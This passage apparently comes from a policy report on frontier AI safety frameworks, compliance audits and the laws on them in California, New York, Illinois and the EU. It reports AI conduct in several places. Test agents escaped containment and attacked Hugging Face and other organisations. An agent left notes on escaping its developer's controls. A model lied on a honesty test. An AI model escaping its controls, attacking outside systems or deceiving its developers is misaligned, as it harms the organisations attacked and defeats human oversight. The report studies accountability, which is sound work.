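However, 40 attackers would also get help if the careful company stayed and lowered its safeguards to its rival's level. In this example, the argument gives the company a good reason to keep its model available but no reason to weaken its safeguards. The argument is also less convincing for dangers that come from training a new model. If a company is training a model that might escape its control, pausing removes that danger for as long as the pause lasts, even if a competitor later trains something similar.

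The pauses of 2026 are further evidence against the strongest versions of the argument. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute observed that companies would support a pause only if many others, including Chinese developers, agreed to the same verifiable terms, and that none had promised to pause first. OpenAI then paused some of its training twice without such an agreement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its own pause. These examples show that companies can afford short pauses, but a year's delay might cost them much more.

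A company that blames its competitors for its weaker promises should be pushing for rules that apply to every company. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to get such rules than its own reasoning called for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would put outside evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

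### Telling adaptation from weakening

An evaluator can start by looking for a public record of each change and the reasons for it. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to explain their changes to the EU's AI Office, but not always to the public. Anthropic's record is unusually good, with a changelog and marked-up copies showing most of its edits. But for version 3.0, the largest change of all, it listed no marked-up copy, so readers had to compare the old and new clauses themselves. The changelog entry only calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation.

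A fixed risk tolerance would make the comparison much easier. In the earlier example, a company had a limit of 0.01 catastrophes per year, so its safeguards had to remove 95 percent of an estimated risk of 0.2. If better evidence halves the estimate to 0.1, the company can lower the requirement to 90 percent and stay within its limit, so it has adapted. If the evidence hasn't changed, the same reduction leaves a risk of 0.02, twice the limit, and the company has weakened its standard. A competitor's carelessness doesn't change this calculation, because it doesn't make the company's own model safer.

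Hardly any company has stated such a limit, so evaluators can rarely apply this test strictly. Anthropic's earlier promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels" was vague, but it at least concerned the risk from the company's own models. In version 3.0, Anthropic aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs, and it can consider the risks from other developers. That makes it harder to say what evidence would count against releasing a model.

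Outside reviewers could also examine a revision before it takes effect. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it comes into force. After version 3.0 appeared, readers noticed two passages that needed clarifying, including the definition of the threshold for automated research. Anthropic corrected them five weeks later. Before the revision took effect, reviewers with a draft might have found the same problems, and could have asked why the company was removing its pause commitment while the decision could still be changed.

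The timing of a revision can be revealing too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the old threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the resulting risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework replaced the threshold with a much higher one. It looks as though Anthropic raised a threshold that its next model might have reached. But Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its more capable new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, so it did some of the work that the old threshold would have required.

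When a company changes its rules soon after worrying results, the timing should prompt closer scrutiny, but it cannot prove a bad motive. OpenAI, for example, made its rules stricter soon after such results. Companies could remove much of the doubt by judging each model under the rules in force when they began training it and applying any looser rules only to later models.

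## How can outsiders tell whether a company follows its framework?

Outsiders can learn from a good changelog which rules a company had in force on a given day, but not whether anyone followed them. A policy team can promise safety tests for every model before release even when the engineers who run the tests are a week behind and the launch date is fixed. A company that ignores its framework can therefore publish almost the same documents as one that follows it.

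### What outsiders can see

Most public evidence about a company's practice comes from the company itself. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a model report (also called a model card or system card) describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Outsiders can compare the report with the tests the company promised in its framework, but the company decides what to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others left out.

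Outside testers can check some claims directly. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company in September 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers often get little time and limited access to the model. They also may not be free to publish their results. Outsiders who tested GPT-5 before its release had to sign confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). After the release, they could test the public version and publish without approval.

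Incident disclosures and whistleblowers can reveal failures that would not appear in any model report. Both sources are incomplete, because a company can disclose only the incidents it notices, and employees who speak out may risk their careers. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so after journalists revealed that it had restricted what departing staff could say about the company.

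An independent audit could combine all of this evidence with the company's internal records.

### Comparing promises with conduct

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments that companies began making to the US government in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models, and used public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

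A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public documentation. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but had not promised to publish how, and publishing too much detail could help thieves. The method could also be too generous. The researchers counted only what companies disclosed deliberately, so a journalist's report of a broken promise would not have changed the company's score.

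*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what companies do when outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 concerned possible safety hazards in identifiable models or companies. The researchers judged 179 of these to be significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

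The study counted a response only if the company publicly credited a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would therefore look the same as one that ignored it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 significant findings counted as unaddressed, the true unaddressed share would be 43 percent instead of 86 percent. The study is much better evidence that companies rarely disclose their responses than that they rarely respond.

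Neither study tested whether companies followed their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, comes closer by tracking suspected violations. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes one from February 2026, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance", but Google said its evaluation of the older model still applied. It later said it had also run further tests, and a week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

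This is a good reason to ask Google for its test records, but it doesn't prove a violation, since Google may have done the tests without publishing the results. The Midas Project looks for suspicious cases, so outsiders can't tell from its collection how often companies keep their promises.

### Grok 4's missing model report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

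It is less clear which promise xAI broke by not releasing the report. By signing the Seoul commitments, xAI had agreed to be open about how it put its safety framework into practice. But the framework was still a draft made up largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and the final version was months overdue. Missing that deadline was a clear breach, while the missing report mainly went against the intent of the commitments and the usual practice of other leading developers.

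xAI published a complete framework and a Grok 4 model card in August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted soon afterwards, argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk. xAI then published reports for later models, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April 2026. The improvement did not last. In July 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 with no model card or safety results, according to the news site Forkast.

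Anyone could see that the report was missing, so this lapse was among the easiest to detect. Most promises concern work inside the company, and disputes about them are much harder to resolve.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards against misalignment its framework required for such a model, and had therefore broken California's new law, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

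The disputed rule comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capabilities, the safeguards column lists strong protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. According to the risk column beside it, such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning an ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

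OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had concluded from indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

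The critics' reading is more natural, because a condition on a safeguard would normally appear beside that safeguard. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the safeguards exist to reduce the risk in the next column, and that risk may not arise if the model can't act alone for long.

The evidence about the model's autonomy is also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card reported that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But it failed every challenge in the security firm Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks. Both results could be true if the model had improved without becoming fully autonomous.

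Outsiders also don't know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model or with what protections. They would need this information to judge whether the company complied with the rule, which applies to large-scale internal use. An auditor could find it out quickly. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the dispute has not led to a public ruling.

The Midas Project made a further allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate framework to comply with the law. It promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then published no tiers for three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and that its older Preparedness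 Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The rule seems clearer this time, but outsiders still cannot tell whether staff never assigned the tiers or assigned them without publishing them.

### How an audit would work

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out the choices involved in checking a company against its own framework. They call this a "review" because "audit" often implies a legal requirement and a more formal process, but the steps are similar. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company from earlier, has promised to test every new version of its coding model for hacking ability before anyone uses it.

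Larkspur and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope, including which period, models and promises it will cover. If they include only the public product, the auditor could miss an experimental version that Larkspur's engineers use with the filters switched off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. The paper says auditors should examine the entire company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

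**Criteria.** Next, the auditor turns the promise into controls that are easy to check. For example, each version should have a dated test result and a named approver, and the release system should block any version without a result. If Larkspur had promised only to test "where appropriate", almost any conduct would comply. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify promises too vague to check, which would give the company a reason to rewrite them.

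To check whether a company follows its framework, an auditor asks for several kinds of evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to be responsible. Internal reports and approval emails show whether a procedure exists, and interviews with staff can reveal whether people use it. Employees may hold back if they fear retaliation, so the auditor needs to be able to interview them in private. System logs and the models provide the most direct evidence, but they are also the most sensitive.

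Auditors can rarely check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company released 40 versions of a model in a year and skipped a required test for four of them. An auditor who checked ten versions at random would have a 30 percent chance of missing all four. Checking 20 would reduce that to about 5 percent. The auditor should also rerun some of the tests and confirm that the versions the company tested were the ones it released.

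The auditor gives an opinion on whether Larkspur complied and reports how confident readers can be in that opinion. Larkspur may correct factual errors, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate the result.

Larkspur could publish anything from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed report that includes planned fixes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of the audit's scope, overall result and limitations.

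Contracts can undermine this last step. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause can let a developer keep bad findings secret and disclose only that a review occurred. It also describes a better arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report and gave up any right to approve the report. Even then, METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

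### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" could describe two weeks of testing or several years of close supervision. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, and a little internal information | Possible already |
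| 2: Moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, safety cases, decision records and past incidents, with staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: High | Several years | Full model internals and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At these two levels, auditors can catch honest mistakes but would probably miss deliberate fraud. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. If nobody lied, a second-level audit would probably have been enough to establish how OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex.

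Any result can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. Checking who makes decisions once a year may be enough, but a filter that engineers adjust every week needs to be checked more often.

### Following the rules and having good ones

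Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. Larkspur could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review, because its filter stopped 95 percent of attackers, as promised, but left twenty times the risk that the government allowed.

xAI's August 2025 framework shows why the two need separate answers. It ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. An auditor checking compliance would ask whether the framework contained that exception. An adequacy reviewer would ask why a model that lies 49 percent of the time should be acceptable, and whether the test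 has much to do with the danger of losing control.

Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if the rules are weak. For example, Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the separate framework it wrote to comply with California's law, because the company designed that framework to be easy to pass. This is a good reason not to treat a clean compliance audit as proof of safety. But compliance audits would still be useful, because a strict framework does no good if staff ignore it, and audits would make it harder for companies to get credit for promises they don't keep.

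### Who pays the auditor?

Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for income, so they have a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it, including consulting. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms.

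Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient terms, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and choose the auditors.

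These remedies should help with independence, but financial auditors have another advantage. They check accounts against rules that an independent board wrote, under the supervision of a federal regulator. An AI company writes its own framework, so even a completely independent auditor may have to apply the client's rules.

The risk of leaks is easier to deal with. Auditors could leak trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to attackers, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But banks and defence contractors already let auditors see sensitive material, and AI companies could use the same precautions, such as secure reading rooms, background checks and records of every file an auditor opens.

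The shortage of qualified auditors may take longer to fix. The four largest accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but have little experience with frontier AI, while organisations such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing them. There are still very few specialists, and if the same people help write a company's framework, test its models and audit the results, they will be checking their own work.

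Legislators have had to allow for the shortage of AI auditors. A July 2025 draft of California's law would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The draft delayed that requirement to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law left the audits out, though Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement.

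### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit in November. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The attorney general also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has responded that it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

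*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites news reports that Google's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies. It also cites Anthropic's investigation of unintended actions by its own models.

These incidents are good evidence that the companies' containment and monitoring were not strong enough. It is much harder to tell what went wrong with a framework, because several explanations could fit the same attack:

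| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff ignored a rule | Records of skipped tests or monitoring that staff had switched off |
| Staff followed the rules, but the rules were too weak | Complete records showing that every required safeguard was running |
| The framework did not cover the activity | Rules for public release but none for training or internal tests |
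| The company had accepted a small risk and was unlucky | A credible estimate of that risk, written before the incident |

Some public evidence supports the first explanation. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls. If the reports are true, the disconnected monitoring is better evidence of OpenAI's practice than the attack is, because it would have been a lapse even if no agent had escaped.

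Other evidence could support either of the first two explanations. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which calls for a halt to further development. If OpenAI knew this before the attack and continued development, it ignored its framework. If its tests failed to detect these abilities, staff could have followed the rules and still been unprepared.

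The attack also makes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex look more important, because the safeguards at issue were meant for models that might get around OpenAI's controls during internal use. But the attack involved other, experimental models, so it can't show that OpenAI broke the rule in February.

A single incident could be bad luck. If four companies each kept the chance of a serious escape to 1 percent a year, there would still be an 11 percent chance of at least one escape within three years. Bad luck is a much less convincing explanation for more than 80 losses of control at one company, though some of those may have been minor. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so ranking companies by the number they disclose would reward those that search least.

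Investigators need internal records from before the attack to choose between the explanations. METR carried out a brief independent investigation in August, but it focused on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. European regulators have also requested information. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the lawsuit goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the test results, monitoring logs and approvals that an auditor would have asked for at the start.

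## What do laws demand of company frameworks, and who judges them?

A court that obtained OpenAI's records would compare them with what the law required, which varies widely by jurisdiction. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. In the EU, a developer must be able to show a regulator that its model's risk is acceptable.

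| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and hire a yearly auditor | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |
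| Who checks | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Independent auditor and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in all three American laws apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. If such a company had $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

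### Publishing a framework and keeping to it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including how the company sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

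The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its risks. A company that honestly follows a weak framework does none of these things. The law requires the company to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model, but the company decides how much protection is enough.

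Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect publish a framework saying "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That may overstate the gap, because a court might decide that a promise to do nothing doesn't meet the law's definition of a framework. But a company could probably comply with a few vague sentences on each of the ten subjects.

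The law can even make vague promises more attractive. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company from earlier, promises to run the hacking test on every version of its coding model, then releases 40 versions in a year and skips the test for four of them. If a court counted each lapse separately, Larkspur could owe up to $4 million. Had it promised to test versions only "where appropriate", it could skip 20 tests and probably owe nothing.

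New York's legislature first passed a stronger law. The version that ARI described required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and not to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A court could have ruled against a company under that standard even if the company had followed its framework perfectly. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes also cut the largest fines by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

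The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dropped the reasonableness standard and copied most of California's duties, but it is still somewhat stricter than California's law. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They will also pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider requiring companies to report or publish more. It could therefore make a company add detail to a vague framework, but the law doesn't clearly allow it to decide how safe a model must be.

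### The argument over "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach. It starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules could entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise. In return, they must disclose evidence that government bodies can check and lawmakers can use to write better laws later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) made a similar case, calling the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

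Technical tests can go out of date quickly, which is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute. If California's 2025 law had set a limit based on the Cybench hacking test, the limit would have been useless by July 2026, when the best models had nearly mastered the test.

ARI replies that SB 53 includes little verification. The state has no routine way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The expert report that first proposed "trust but verify" warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. ARI also points out that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model it has already released. The company would have to act only if its own framework required it, and it could remove that promise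 by publishing a new version.

ARI called SB 53 a good first step and was mainly arguing against copying it into federal law. Some of its objections matter less in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update the law much more easily than Congress could. But the objection about verification applies there too. A need for flexibility doesn't explain why the law leaves out audits, since an auditor can check a framework no matter how often the company revises it.

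A general duty to act reasonably, like the one New York removed, also allows flexibility. Courts apply such duties to many other technologies without specifying technical details in advance. But a company might not know whether its safeguards were reasonable until a court ruled on them, possibly after a disaster.

The law may also produce less evidence than its supporters hoped. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have no duty to report an agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, as happened in 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, late changes to the bill narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual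 harm. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement that companies publish their assessments of internal use, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The Carnegie report accepts that SB 53 should not be the final law, and says California needs more capable evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors to the report now work for organisations with a stake in how the state applies the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the earlier expert report, is at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Another contributor works for the state office that receives incident reports. Carnegie discloses these moves, and the argument about evidence doesn't depend on who makes it, but the conclusion that companies deserve this much discretion still needs support from people without such ties.

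### Yearly audits in Illinois

Earlier attempts to require audits elsewhere failed. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Early drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also included audit requirements, which lawmakers later removed.

Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so the first audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

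The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses its auditor. The Act also doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract, like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, would count as a financial interest.

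Auditors will have a right to see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers can impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on site or limiting the notes they take. These rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to support a critical finding if the company disputes it.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. It must describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but the Act allows the company to redact their copy too, so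 they may not see everything the auditor found.

The auditor therefore gives an opinion on compliance and does not have to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Larkspur could pass the audit even though its filter left far too much risk. The auditor might still find problems that affect safety, such as a manager who is supposed to halt dangerous releases but has never been able to overrule the sales team.

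Levi and colleagues suggest that companies try a practice audit before the law requires audits. This would give them time to fix problems and could show them which of their promises are too vague for an auditor to check.

### Showing that risk is acceptable in the EU

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that explains how it will keep these risks acceptable.

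Measure 1.1 of the chapter specifies what the framework must contain. A company must describe and justify its criteria for accepting risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of capability, and the points during development when it will run extra tests. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far. This estimate should make it harder for a company to claim that it had no time to prepare for a dangerous ability discovered just before a launch.

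Under Measure 4.1, the company divides each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Larkspur, for instance, might put its model in a tier for completing simple hacking tasks and define the next tier as completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It would then explain why its safeguards make both the cyberattack risk at the current tier and the combined systemic risk acceptable.

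Larkspur would also need a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and attackers can get around safeguards. It might treat its model as having reached the next tier once the model completed 24 of the 32 steps. Measure 4.2 allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

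The company still chooses its own limits, and it may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of estimating a probability. But it must defend its choices to a regulator, which no American state requires. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. Before releasing a model, the company must also prepare a report with a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold.

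The phrase "state-of-the-art" makes the standard depend partly on what other companies and researchers are doing, so companies will have to improve their frameworks as better methods appear. But if the whole industry does something badly, as it does with setting risk tolerances, matching the best available practice would not be enough. The separate requirement that risks be acceptable lets a regulator reject a company's reasoning even if every competitor reasons the same way.

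Measure 1.3 requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". To assess adequacy, companies consider whether their measures suit the risks from their models now and over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, they list the times they failed to follow the framework and explain why.

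A serious incident involving a similar model at another company can also trigger a reassessment. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a competitor testing similar agents might have had to check its own framework, even if nothing had gone wrong in its tests. Companies must record how and why they made each update in a changelog with a version number and date. Anthropic's one-line entry for its February 2026 rewrite would not meet this requirement without the linked explanation.

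The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. A signatory normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This limit is a clear improvement on the confidentiality agreements for testing GPT-5 before its release.

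### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act on the Commission's behalf. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information.

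These powers depend on having people who can judge a safety argument. When the European Commission's chapter came out, the independent experts who led its drafting warned that the office needed many more technical specialists. They recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the rules on systemic risk, which would give the unit roughly 7 to 20 people per company. If the Act's threshold for computing power came to cover hundreds of models, as the drafters feared, even a unit of that size could examine only a few closely. They also complained that nobody at the office had the job of tracking the latest AI developments, which would make it hard to know what "state-of-the-art" meant at a given time.

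### The first European inquiry

The AI Office's first major test concerns the agents that escaped during testing in 2026. The breaches included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Early coverage, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had called this an investigation. Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc adds that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January.

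Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the breaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing their models when the breaches occurred. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

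Both readings have some support. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks another company is acting in the real world. But the companies intended their tests to be closed, and the exception seems aimed at deliberate trials outside a laboratory. The Code is clearer than the Act because it covers risks throughout development as well as after release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Commission's powers beyond what the Act allows.

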